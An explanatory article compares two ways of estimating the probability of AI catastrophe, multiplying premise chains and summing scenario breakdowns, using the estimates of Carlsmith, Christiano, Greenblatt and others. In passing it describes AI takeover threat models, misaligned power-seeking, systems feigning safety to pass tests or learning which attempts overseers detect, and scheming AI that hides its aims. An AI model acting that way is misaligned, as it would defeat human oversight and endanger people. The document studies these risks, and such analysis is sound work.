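# Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe by scenarios and by chains of premises

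## What are the two ways of breaking down an AI catastrophe estimate?

An AI catastrophe estimate, casually called p(doom), is the probability someone assigns to artificial intelligence doing humanity enormous and lasting harm. That harm may be an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. It may also be an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human aims gain lasting control over the world, though some or even most people might survive. Neither has ever happened, so the published numbers are degrees of belief rather than rates calculated from past cases. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, called his own figure "highly-unstable" and cared less about defending it than about laying out the arguments so that others could dispute them.

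Critics have little to dispute in a single number, which is one reason researchers break the estimate into parts. Some list the steps needed for a catastrophe and multiply their probabilities. Others divide the future into scenarios, estimate the risk in each and add up the results.

### Multiplying steps

To build a premise chain, the estimator lists things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. The estimator gives the first a probability, then gives each later one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. The estimate is the product of these probabilities.

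Carlsmith's chain has six steps, all with a deadline of 2070. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would involve. Second, there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. Third, systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the product of the six probabilities at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

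In symbols, with C for the catastrophe and s1, s2, s3 for the steps:

P(C) = P(s1) × P(s2 given s1) × P(s3 given s1 and s2) × ...

Mathematicians call this the chain rule. It holds for any events, whether or not they influence one another, provided that every factor after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing if another has happened. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that A happens. Carlsmith marks the dependence explicitly. For example, his fourth premise carries a note meaning "given premises one to three".

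No factor in the formula can exceed 100%, so adding a step to a chain can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. The total also covers only those futures in which every listed step occurs. For example, if a few people used perfectly obedient AI to seize a country and then the world, Carlsmith's fourth step would be false, and his total would not include the case, however bad the result. Carlsmith himself says that his subject is one specific worry among many. The talk *Will AI end everything?* is also limited to a single argument, about bad AI agents coming to control the future, and its speaker tells the audience that anyone who wants an overall guess should think about other things as well.

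### Adding up cases

In a scenario breakdown the estimator starts from a set of cases, gives each case a probability, and judges how likely a catastrophe would be within it. With w1, w2, w3 for the cases, or worlds:

P(C) = P(w1) × P(C given w1) + P(w2) × P(C given w2) + P(w3) × P(C given w3) + ...

This is the law of total probability. It works only if the cases form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover every possibility, so their probabilities sum to 100%. Nobody can name everything that might happen, so estimators usually add a residual scenario, an "anything else" case that takes the remaining probability. An estimator who leaves it out implicitly assumes either that the listed futures are the only ones or that the unlisted ones are safe.

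The total is a weighted average of the risks in the separate cases, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. It is also called a marginal probability, meaning one that doesn't assume which case holds.

### One example, both ways

Take a simple future with two possibilities. Governments and companies slow AI development down, with probability 20%, or they race, with probability 80%. Catastrophe has probability 10% in the slowdown and 40% in the race. The scenario breakdown gives

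20% × 10% + 80% × 40% = 2% + 32% = 34%.

We can split the catastrophe into two steps: AI seeks power, and then it succeeds. In the slowdown, AI has a 25% chance of seeking power and, if it does, a 40% chance of succeeding. In the race, the chances are 50% and 80%. These match the risks already given, since 25% × 40% = 10% and 50% × 80% = 40%. Counting outcomes across a hundred equally likely futures makes this easier to see.

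| | Slowdown | Race | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| AI seeks power | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| AI seeks power and succeeds | 2 | 32 | 34 |

The scenario breakdown uses the two middle columns. 2 of the 20 slowdown futures and 32 of the 80 race futures end badly, for a total of 34 out of 100. The premise chain uses only the right-hand column, where AI seeks power in 45 of the 100 futures and succeeds in 34 of those 45, or 75.6%. Multiplying 45% by 75.6% also gives 34%.

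The 75.6% is the hardest number to guess. It is an average of the two success rates, 40% and 80%, weighted 11% and 89% because 40 of the 45 futures in which AI seeks power are races. An estimator who kept the original weights of 20% and 80% would put the chance of success at 72% and the total at 32.4%. The error is small here, but it can be much larger when the premises are more strongly correlated.

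If a person is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the rules above, both methods must give them the same probability for the same event. If a premise chain gives 5% and a scenario breakdown gives 40%, the gap must come from how somebody elicited the numbers, what one of the estimates leaves out, or who gave them, because the choice between multiplying and adding cannot by itself explain it.

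Elicitation matters because hardly anyone has a finished table like the one above in their head. People come up with a probability when asked, and the form of the question can change it. Psychologists have found, for instance, that people tend to give an event more total probability when they judge its parts separately, which is called the unpacking effect. Either method can also omit routes to disaster. A chain leaves out every route that skips one of its steps, and a scenario breakdown leaves out whatever its author failed to list. Finally, most of the published chains and most of the published breakdowns come from different people, who would very likely disagree even if they all used the same method.

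Because the two methods should agree, a forecaster can check an estimate by making it both ways. If the totals differ, at least one input must change, but the forecaster can't tell which one from the arithmetic alone.

### Kinds of outcome and kinds of world

Scenario breakdowns come in two forms that are easy to confuse, since writers call the cases "scenarios" in both.

One way is to divide the future by outcome. The bad outcomes in the blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) include the use of AI for catastrophic cyberattacks or for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm, the loss of control over misaligned systems, and the concentration of power among a few people. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano assigned probabilities to a similar list, and his figures appear in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. He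 gave a 46% chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. AI takeover accounts for 22 percentage points of that, with 15 for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for takeover by the still smarter systems that AI builds later. Another 9 points are for most people dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The remaining 15 points cover other ways to spoil the future, such as a lasting dystopia.

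When each case is itself a catastrophe, the risk given the case is 100%, so the estimator needs only one probability per case and adds them up. If the cases overlap, the total will be too high. Christiano also gave 20% to most humans dying within those ten years, but 11 of those 20 percentage points come from deaths caused by a takeover, which his 22% for takeover already includes. The probability of takeover or mass death is therefore 22% + 20% − 11%, or 31%, rather than 42%. Misuse and concentration of power can overlap in the same way, since a small group might use an AI-designed weapon to take over a country.

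The other form divides the future by the conditions that precede the outcome, such as a race, a slowdown or a treaty. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes five such worlds by how much political will there is to deal with the problem. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the United States government secures a lead of one to three years, and in Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of some months for safety work. Plan D has only a small team inside a company, with limited computing power, and Plan E has almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E. By 2026 he had raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.

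None of these percentages is an overall estimate. To compute a total from a breakdown by kind of world, a reader needs both the chance of each world and the risk within it. This kind of breakdown also shows how much a policy change might reduce the total risk. In the worked example, raising the chance of a slowdown from 20% to 50% would lower the total from 34% to 25%, even if the risk within each world stayed the same. A list of outcomes can't show this effect because each entry already averages over races and slowdowns.

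Possible worlds are harder to separate clearly than outcomes. CFG, a Brussels think tank, published five futures and placed them on a chart with the speed of AI progress on one axis and the concentration of AI development on the other. CFG cautions that neither dimension is precisely defined and that the placements are approximate. The chart is precise enough for telling stories, but to assign probabilities to the futures, someone would have to draw borders between the five points and add a residual scenario for the rest of the chart.

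The two forms can be used together if they are kept separate. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, contains one list of possible futures and another of problems that superintelligence would bring, including misuse, job loss and a third world war. Merging the lists would make the total wrong, because a race can end in a war and the same future would then be counted twice.

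### What must match before anyone compares totals

Christiano's 46% and Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% are answers to different questions. The questions differ in the event, the deadline, the assumed condition and the causes counted.

The event being estimated is the easiest part to check and the part that headlines most often blur. Christiano gave three different probabilities at the same time: 22% for takeover, 20% for mass death and 46% for an irreversibly damaged future. Anyone who quotes one of them as "his p(doom)" is deciding for him which event counts as doom.

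Deadlines are more awkward. Carlsmith's is a calendar year, 2070. Christiano's clock starts whenever powerful AI arrives, which he defines as AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and runs for ten years from there. Between calendar dates a rough conversion is possible. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* uses the formula

1 − P(by 2100) = (1 − p)^75

where p is the risk in a single year and humanity has to come through 75 of them in a row. A 10% risk by 2100 is then about 0.14% a year, and over the first 25 years it comes to about 3.5%. The formula assumes that the risk is equally large every year, which few people who worry about AI believe. Someone who expects powerful AI in the 2030s, and expects the danger to come soon after, may give almost the same figure for 2050 as for 2100.

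The assumed condition is whatever is treated as given in an estimate. Carlsmith assumes very little, and the first factor in his product is the chance that suitable AI becomes feasible by 2070. Other estimates assume that powerful AI is built, and multiplying them by the probability of that happening gives the overall risk. For example, a 40% risk given powerful AI by 2070 and a 50% chance of powerful AI by 2070 give a 20% risk overall. The condition can also be a policy. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the forecaster Eli Lifland gives a 25% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover if the United States attempts a near-maximum-speed race from early 2029. The implied 75% risk applies to that race and is not comparable to someone else's average over all policies.

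The last difference is in which causes the estimates count. Carlsmith counts only misaligned AI that seeks power, while Christiano's 46% also includes wars, terrorism and bad collective decisions in a period of rapid change. Christiano's 22% for takeover is therefore the closest match to Carlsmith's figure, so more than half of the apparent gap comes from what each estimate counts rather than from the reasoning behind it. Part of the remaining gap may come from the deadline and the condition, because Carlsmith's total covers futures in which the technology is not feasible by 2070, and these add no risk.

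## What do the published premise-chain estimates claim?

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to examine the beliefs behind its work on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that one aim of that research was to let a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust the organization's staff follow their reasoning, and then either accept it or show where it went wrong. A premise chain suits this purpose because a critic can object to a particular step.

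### Carlsmith's six premises

These are the probabilities that Carlsmith gave in April 2021, all with a deadline of 2070.

| Premise | Assumes | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | nothing | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | timelines | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | both premises above | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | all three above | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | all four above | 40% | 5.4% |
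| Catastrophe | all five above | 95% | 5.1% |

The cause of disaster throughout is misaligned power-seeking, in which AI systems try to gain or keep power in ways their designers did not intend, because their objectives are faulty. Carlsmith contrasts this with an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of faulty objectives, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. The harm could be serious, but the system isn't trying to stop anyone from fixing it. He expects power-seeking to be common among capable systems with bad objectives because power helps with almost any goal. In one OpenAI experiment, AI players in a game of hide and seek learned to seize and lock blocks and ramps, although the researchers rewarded them only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders.

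The timelines premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), whether or not anyone has built one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is highly capable and makes plans, but it doesn't qualify because it models only the Go board and so can't represent how power over people would be useful. Carlsmith gave the premise a probability of 65% and thought anything below 10% would be "weirdly confident". He drew on research by his colleagues, including Ajeya Cotra's projection from the human brain and from trends in machine learning, which put more than 65% on "transformative" AI by 2070. He also cited a survey of experts but advised against giving it much weight, since the median answers for the 2060s ranged from 3% to more than 50% depending on how the surveyors phrased the question.

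Carlsmith gives an 80% probability that, if such systems are feasible, people will have strong incentives to build them. He uses the word "incentives" broadly. If customers want tables and the cheapest tables are flammable, he counts that as an incentive to build flammable tables, even though nobody wants a fire. Similarly, a company might want only a capable system but end up with a planning, strategically aware one because that is what its training methods produce. His main reason for the 80% is that planning and understanding the wider world are useful for tasks such as running a business. The other 20% covers a future in which specialized systems do the work without together forming an agent. Carlsmith was wary of his own sense of what a task requires, since people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI will need for a human task.

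The alignment difficulty premise is that an APS system that never seeks power in unintended ways, in any situation it meets in use, will be *much* harder to build than one that fails this standard but still looks attractive enough to deploy. One reason to believe this is that current training methods reward measurable behavior and give developers no direct control over the objectives behind it. But training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, testing should expose many failures, and fifty years is a long time for research. A system could defeat the tests by pretending to be safe. Carlsmith considers that possible, but only under fairly specific conditions, because the system would have to care about getting deployed, gain enough from it, and escape detection by people looking for such deception. He found the premise hard to put a number on and settled on 40%.

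The high-impact failures premise is that deployed systems seek power and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that nobody would release anything so dangerous. In reply, he imagines a laboratory of genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than people, who could quickly design a vaccine during a pandemic. He argues that somebody would put them to work, and that those who refused would fall behind. He gives the premise a 65% probability because many people will be able to make such decisions and their caution will vary widely. He goes no higher because smaller failures should give warning first and almost everyone involved has reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

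Disempowerment requires the damage to grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. No single AI needs to rule the world, and Carlsmith does not assume that AI suddenly leaps ahead. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, so a frightening enough AI failure might bring recalls, laws and treaties. But he also notes that climate change has been on governments' agendas since the late 1960s, and they still haven't solved it. He puts the probability that the loss of control becomes complete at 40%.

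Carlsmith gives 95% to the last premise, that this loss would be an existential catastrophe, though he says he had not thought about it very much. The remaining 5% allows for AI systems that take over and then make something good of the future, but he doubts that intelligence alone would lead them to value the right things.

The whole calculation is

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 5.1%.

In 2021, Carlsmith rounded this to 5% and added that he would probably raise it to 6% or 7% to include power-seeking catastrophes that skip one of the steps. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A system that no one would choose to deploy might escape from a laboratory, or AI that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway.

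### How the total responds to its parts

Doubling the probability of any one premise doubles the total, but only two of Carlsmith's premises are low enough to double. These are alignment difficulty and disempowerment, both at 40%, and raising either to 80% brings the total from 5.1% to 10.3%. A reader who now regards the timelines premise as certain would raise the total only to 7.9%, if the other five numbers stayed the same. They probably shouldn't, because Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty allows for half a century of research, and researchers will have had much less time if APS systems arrive much sooner.

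Modest disagreements about each premise can also produce a large disagreement about the total. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of Carlsmith's report, gives its own probabilities for the same six premises: 75%, 90%, 55%, 85%, 50% and 90%. None is more than 20 percentage points from Carlsmith's, and the one for catastrophe is lower than his. Their product is 14%, nearly three times his total. Reviewers who estimated the same premises disagreed by far more.

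That summary also includes a small simulation that drew six probabilities at random between 10% and 90%, multiplied them, and repeated this 100,000 times. Most of the products were below 5%. The average was between 1% and 2%, as expected, since six independent factors that average 50% have an average product of 1.6%. A long chain therefore usually gives a low total even when its probabilities are arbitrary, so a low total is only as credible as the reasons for each probability.

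When Carlsmith used the lowest and highest values he found reasonable for the premises, his total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. Six premises of 32% each give 0.1%, and six of 86% each give 40%, so the total can vary proportionally more than the premises do. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

The estimate changed more lastingly in May 2022, when he added a note raising it to more than 10%. The note contains only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed. If he raised the probability of only one of the six, it must have been alignment difficulty or disempowerment, and the new value must have been at least 78%, because setting any of the other four to 100% leaves the total below 8%. It seems more likely that he raised several.

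Carlsmith's later statements are vaguer. In the 2025 post announcing his move to the AI company Anthropic, he still put the chance that frontier AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits, which could mean no change since 2022 or a large increase. He also described himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than a typical Anthropic employee.

### The appendix: fewer premises, and positive ones

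An argument may seem more or less convincing when it has fewer steps or is worded as a case for safety rather than doom. Carlsmith restated the argument three times in an appendix to check whether this was affecting his numbers.

| Version | Probabilities | Implied catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Original six premises | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40%, 95% | 5.1% |
| Three negative premises | 65%, 35%, 20% | 4.6% |
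| Three positive premises | 35%, 65%, 80% | 4.6% |
| Six positive premises | 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60%, 5% | 5.1% |

The three-premise argument has no separate step for incentives, and it combines high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe in one step, to which Carlsmith assigns a 20% probability. He lowers the probability of the alignment difficulty premise from 40% to 35% because he no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying. In the positive versions, each premise is that a step will *not* happen, given that all the earlier ones did. Carlsmith rounds every result to a 5% chance of catastrophe or, equivalently, a 95% chance of avoiding it.

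The total hardly changes with the wording, but this is only weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. Each positive number is 100% minus its negative counterpart, so once Carlsmith had made them consistent, the totals had to agree. He found the cross-check somewhat helpful, but doubted that it did much to reduce bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would give the different versions to different people.

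The three-premise argument's total of 4.6% should be at least as high as the six-premise argument's 5.1%, because the three-premise argument covers all the same futures, plus those in which people build and deploy dangerous systems without strong incentives. The half-point difference is well within the noise that Carlsmith admits to, but it means his estimates are slightly inconsistent, even though he was careful and tried to make them consistent.

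The six positive premises are more useful for showing where Carlsmith's chain breaks. In his estimate, 35 out of 100 futures are safe from this catastrophe because APS systems aren't feasible by 2070. Another 13 are safe because the incentives are weak, and 31 because safe systems aren't much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. In 7 more, no trillion-dollar failure occurs. In 8, AI systems cause damage on that scale but people keep them from taking over. The rest are 5 catastrophes and a fraction of a future in which humanity's disempowerment is benign. Most of the safety in Carlsmith's estimate thus comes from dangerous systems never being built or deployed, and rather little from humanity recovering after things have gone badly wrong.

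Together these cases form a partition, so the premise chain has become a scenario breakdown with the same total.

### A chain of failed survival stories

An estimate can also start from a list of ways to be safe. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) begins with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. The paper describes four "survival stories", or ways this could happen.

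In the technical plateau story, scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In the cultural plateau story, humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful. Extremely powerful AI does arrive in the other two stories. In the alignment story, its goals prevent it from destroying humanity, and in the oversight story, people can reliably detect and disable any system with destructive goals. Cappelen and colleagues borrow the "Swiss cheese" model from the study of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in it and disaster happens only where the holes in all the slices line up.

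Write T, C, A and O for the failure of the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. The probability of doom is then

P(doom) = P(T) × P(C given T) × P(A given T and C) × P(O given T, C and A).

The probability given to each factor depends on the order of the factors. The last factor, for example, is the chance that oversight fails against AI that neither nature nor governments have stopped and whose goals don't rule out destroying humanity. That is presumably a good deal higher than the chance that oversight fails in general.

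Cappelen and colleagues use the formula to make rough estimates from different sets of subjective probabilities. The numbers here are invented to show how the formula behaves. If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of saving humanity once the earlier ones have failed, P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has a 20% chance, P(doom) is 41%, so a person can be fairly pessimistic about every story and still think survival more likely than not. If each has a 10% chance, P(doom) is 66%.

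Carlsmith's numbers roughly fit this formula. The technical plateau has a 35% chance of success. The cultural plateau has a 20% chance, which is his figure for weak incentives, although a lack of demand differs from a ban. Alignment has a 74% chance, which is the chance that safe systems aren't much harder to build or that no high-impact failure follows, and oversight has a 60% chance. The chances of failure are then 65%, 80%, 26% and 40%. Their product is 5.4%, the same figure Carlsmith reaches before applying his catastrophe premise.

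Listing what might save humanity therefore involves the same arithmetic as listing what must go wrong, but the two lists are likely to omit different futures. Carlsmith's total is too low if he overlooks a route to disaster, while Cappelen and colleagues' total is too high if they overlook a route to survival. Rival AI systems might, for example, hold one another in check without anyone having aligned them or being able to switch them off. If this fifth story has a 30% chance of saving humanity after the other four have failed, the 41% in the example above falls to 29%. A survival chain needs an "anything else" story for the same reason that a scenario breakdown needs a residual scenario.

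Discussions of AI risk usually start from humanity's survival and look for what could end it. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply in the same journal, points out that Cappelen and colleagues reverse this by having the decision-maker start from destruction. The reversal doesn't change the probabilities of a perfectly coherent person, but it may shift the burden of proof for anyone else, since a vague or half-imagined step now counts toward doom instead of safety. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, raises a broader worry about the philosophical limits of such "linear" models of risk.

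The deadlines also differ enormously. In reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they are considering whether alignment might fail over thousands of years. A ban on advanced AI that lasted until 2071 would keep the catastrophe out of Carlsmith's total, but it would lower the survival-stories estimate very little unless someone renewed it or used the time to make AI safe. The same views could therefore lead to a much higher number in the survival-stories calculation than in Carlsmith's.

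### Newer estimates from individuals

Since 2025 people have also published step-by-step estimates on forums and personal blogs. In June of that year, Robins (2025) tried to state all his assumptions about existential risk from AI in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*. He wasn't confident that his answer was right and mainly wanted to make productive disagreement easier, much as Carlsmith had. The two decimal places in his estimate aren't evidence of precision, given that Carlsmith's central estimate could change tenfold with his mood.

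A later post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, takes account of recent incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems. Its author gives a 30% chance that companies and governments will respond well enough to fix the problem, reasoning that developers probably won't find and contain a rogue superintelligence in time. Carlsmith's chain implies a 60% chance of recovery at a roughly similar stage. The author had still become more optimistic about this step over the preceding year, because the dangers now seemed more likely to emerge gradually. Carlsmith had also counted early failures as a reason for hope, but he warned that they might become rarer as systems learned which attempts people would detect, and that observers could mistake the decline for progress on safety.

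## What do researchers' scenario-by-scenario estimates claim?

People who give a p(doom) in public usually have several catastrophe scenarios in mind. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for scenarios that range from people using AI as a weapon to AI systems escaping human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Neither figure is broken down by scenario. With a breakdown, a reader who finds one scenario far-fetched can lower its probability and see how much of the total risk is left.

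### Christiano's five outcomes

Christiano published his breakdown in April 2023, after people misinterpreted some numbers he had quoted on a podcast. His figures for takeover (22%), mass death (20%) and an irreversibly damaged future (46%) overlap, so adding them would count some outcomes more than once. They can be divided into five separate outcomes whose probabilities can be added.

| Outcome within ten years of powerful AI | Probability |
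|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most people are still alive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% |
| Neither, but the future is irreversibly damaged in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The two takeover rows add up to the 22%, the two rows in which most people die to the 20%, and all the rows except the bottom one to the 46%.

Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points in Christiano's estimate, and the other 24 lie outside it. He wouldn't describe all of the deaths as coming "from AI". He worries that AI and other technologies will speed up change so much that something else, such as a more destructive war, kills people soon afterward. Carlsmith's total includes nothing that corresponds to the 24 points outside takeover.

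With the bottom row included, the outcomes don't overlap and cover every possibility. The 15% row covers the remaining bad outcomes. Christiano gives examples, including a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and humanity driving itself crazy, but doesn't assign them separate probabilities. Together they are as likely as takeover by systems that humans build, which he also put at 15% and which was the only number he considered really related to his job. He said he had thought about everything else a bit in passing. One reader was surprised that "going crazy" could be roughly as likely as takeover and asked for the reasoning, since such a large and neglected risk might be worth working on.

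The table simplifies Christiano's beliefs. He used "most humans" to mean more than half, and humanity might recover from such a loss. He still counted all 9 percentage points for deaths without a takeover toward the 46%, and later agreed that he had been imprecise. If humanity could recover in a third of those cases, the 46% would fall to 43%. The second row is also less reassuring than it looks, because an AI that has taken over could kill most people after the ten years end.

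Christiano divided the 22% by deaths and, separately, by who builds the system, with 15 points for systems that humans build and 7 for those that AI builds later. He set no deadline for the 7 points, though he thought that almost all of the takeover risk fell within the ten years. He didn't say how many of the 15 points involve mass death, so a reader can't work out the chance that a human-built system takes over and kills most people.

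He told readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. The difference between 9% and 11% therefore means very little. His estimate that takeover accounts for roughly half of the damage is more reliable, but a modest change in the 15% row would shift that too.

### A more skeptical answer to the same question

One commenter responded to Christiano with a breakdown of their own. They first set aside 33% for futures that don't fit any of their categories. In the other 67%, they gave a 10% chance that people misuse AI in an existentially bad way, for instance by having it design weapons. Otherwise the result depends on which comes first, a solution to the alignment problem (60%) or an AI takeover (40%). The commenter published only rounded totals, but this calculation reproduces them:

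- takeover: 67% × 90% × 40% = 24%
- misuse: 67% × 10% = 7%
- a good outcome: 67% × 90% × 60% = 36%
- none of the categories: 33%

The commenter's 31% chance of doom combines takeover and misuse. They thought many people would live reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers, so they put the chance of everyone dying at 15% to 20%.

These cases don't overlap, and a residual case covers all other futures. The commenter didn't estimate the risk within the residual, so the 31% is a minimum. The total would be 64% if every residual future ended in catastrophe, and 46%, the same as Christiano's figure, if catastrophe were as common there as in the other cases.

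At 46%, the commenter's total would still be made up differently, with 36 points for takeover and 10 for misuse, while Christiano has 22 for takeover and 24 for everything else. The commenter saw this as the main disagreement, apart from the unclassified third. They believed that the world is very robust and that derailing it would take active effort. Christiano replied that he considered the world reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures, where no feedback brings things back on course. The commenter agreed, so it is unclear how much of the numerical gap was a settled difference of opinion. The commenter also suspected that the similarity between the two sets of numbers mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject.

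Another forum commenter, by contrast, gave about 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy, and about 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI (systems that hide their real aims) after precautions. They reasoned that people will love AI and may accept losing control in return for speed and comfort. Some of that 40% may not be existential, since countries have lost democracy and regained it. Even so, these three people disagree more about what kind of catastrophe to expect than comparing their totals would suggest.

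### How much depends on effort

Christiano's 22% is an average over everything people might do to prevent a takeover. When a reader asked about a world without any such effort, he raised his estimate for takeover by human-built systems from 15% to about 50%. If nobody ever made an effort, he put the chance of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80% to 90%, provided nothing else went wrong first. He also doubted that "no effort" was a coherent condition, since a company that corrects a deceptive system because customers want a better product is reducing the risk, even if it never thinks about takeover.

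The same reader put the risk of extinction, takeover or disempowerment above 95% if governance is absent or ineffective. On this view, nearly all the uncertainty is about whether governments and companies respond well enough. But by "ineffective" the reader meant that the measures people try prove insufficient for the actual danger, which comes close to assuming the answer. If a catastrophe is what makes measures count as insufficient, the risk given insufficient measures has to be near 100%, and the estimator still faces the hard question of how likely the measures are to be insufficient. Dividing the estimate by scenario is more useful when people can tell which scenario they are in before they know the outcome.

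Greenblatt's Plans A to E, from October 2025, mostly meet this requirement. The cases differ in political will and in the time available for safety work, both at least partly visible in advance. (The AI 2040 scenario also has a Plan A, but that is a separate forecast.) In Plan C, the leading company is two to nine months ahead and uses that lead to hand work over to AI systems quickly, though the result may be "janky". In Plan D, the small team inside a company tries to get safety research out of AI systems and to prepare a plausibly safe handover. In Plan E, the priority is to create political will.

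Greenblatt's 75% risk of takeover in Plan E is well above Christiano's 50%, even though Plan E allows for a little effort rather than none. Part of the gap may be because Christiano's 50% covers only takeover by systems that humans build.

An overall estimate from the plans would be

P(takeover) = P(A) × 7% + P(B) × risk in B + P(C) × risk in C + P(D) × risk in D + P(E) × 75%

Assuming the middle risks lie between the two end values, those values limit this total only to somewhere from 7% to 75%. Plan E would contribute more to the total at a probability of 10% (7.5 points) than Plan A would at 100% (7 points). Moving 10 points of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the total by 6.8 points.

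Revising the risk estimate for one scenario can matter more for deciding what to do than for the total risk. Greenblatt's later revision, which raises the Plan A risk from 7% to about 19%, adds only 1.2 points to the total if Plan A has a 10% chance, and less if Plan A is less likely. But shifting 10 points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would then reduce the total risk by 5.6 points instead of 6.8.

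The 2025 framework leads to the conclusion that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. The value of preparing for a world depends on how likely that world is and how much the preparation would reduce the risk there. Plan A is much safer, so at most 7 points of risk remain to remove. Plan E has plenty of risk, but few people are in a position to remove it.

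The plans only roughly divide up the possible futures. A lead of five years falls between Plans A and B, and the United States might secure a two-year lead that the leading company then wastes. Political will can also change, so a future that starts as Plan D could become Plan B after a frightening accident. There is no residual scenario, so someone who wants a total has to assign each of these futures to the nearest plan. The total would also cover only misaligned AI taking over, so it is comparable with Christiano's 22% rather than his 46%.

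### Dividing a catastrophe that has already happened

Surveys can show whether the disagreement among these individuals is typical. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in August 2020, mostly at leading organizations working on AI safety and governance, and received 75 responses. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% among the following explanations.

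| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world |
| Influence-seeking | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure rather than what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future |
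| War | People fight a war that would not have been existential without developments in AI |
| Misuse | One or more actors deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |
| Other | Anything else |

The scenarios of influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals come from Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The superintelligence scenario comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, though Clarke and colleagues later thought it was probably a mistake to name the scenario after a book that describes many.

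The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. These medians add up to at most 82.5%, so they can't be used as weights in a breakdown. Medians needn't add up to 100% even when every respondent's answers do. For example, if three people are each certain of a different one of three scenarios, the median for every scenario is zero. The means do add up to about 100%, with 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other".

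Most respondents had favorites, even though the medians were nearly equal. Of the respondents, 89% gave at least two of the scenarios 10% or less, and for each scenario at least one respondent gave 70% or more. Clarke and colleagues found that the answers lay, on average, between 9 and 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. This distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different explanation. Few respondents claimed much confidence in their answers. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

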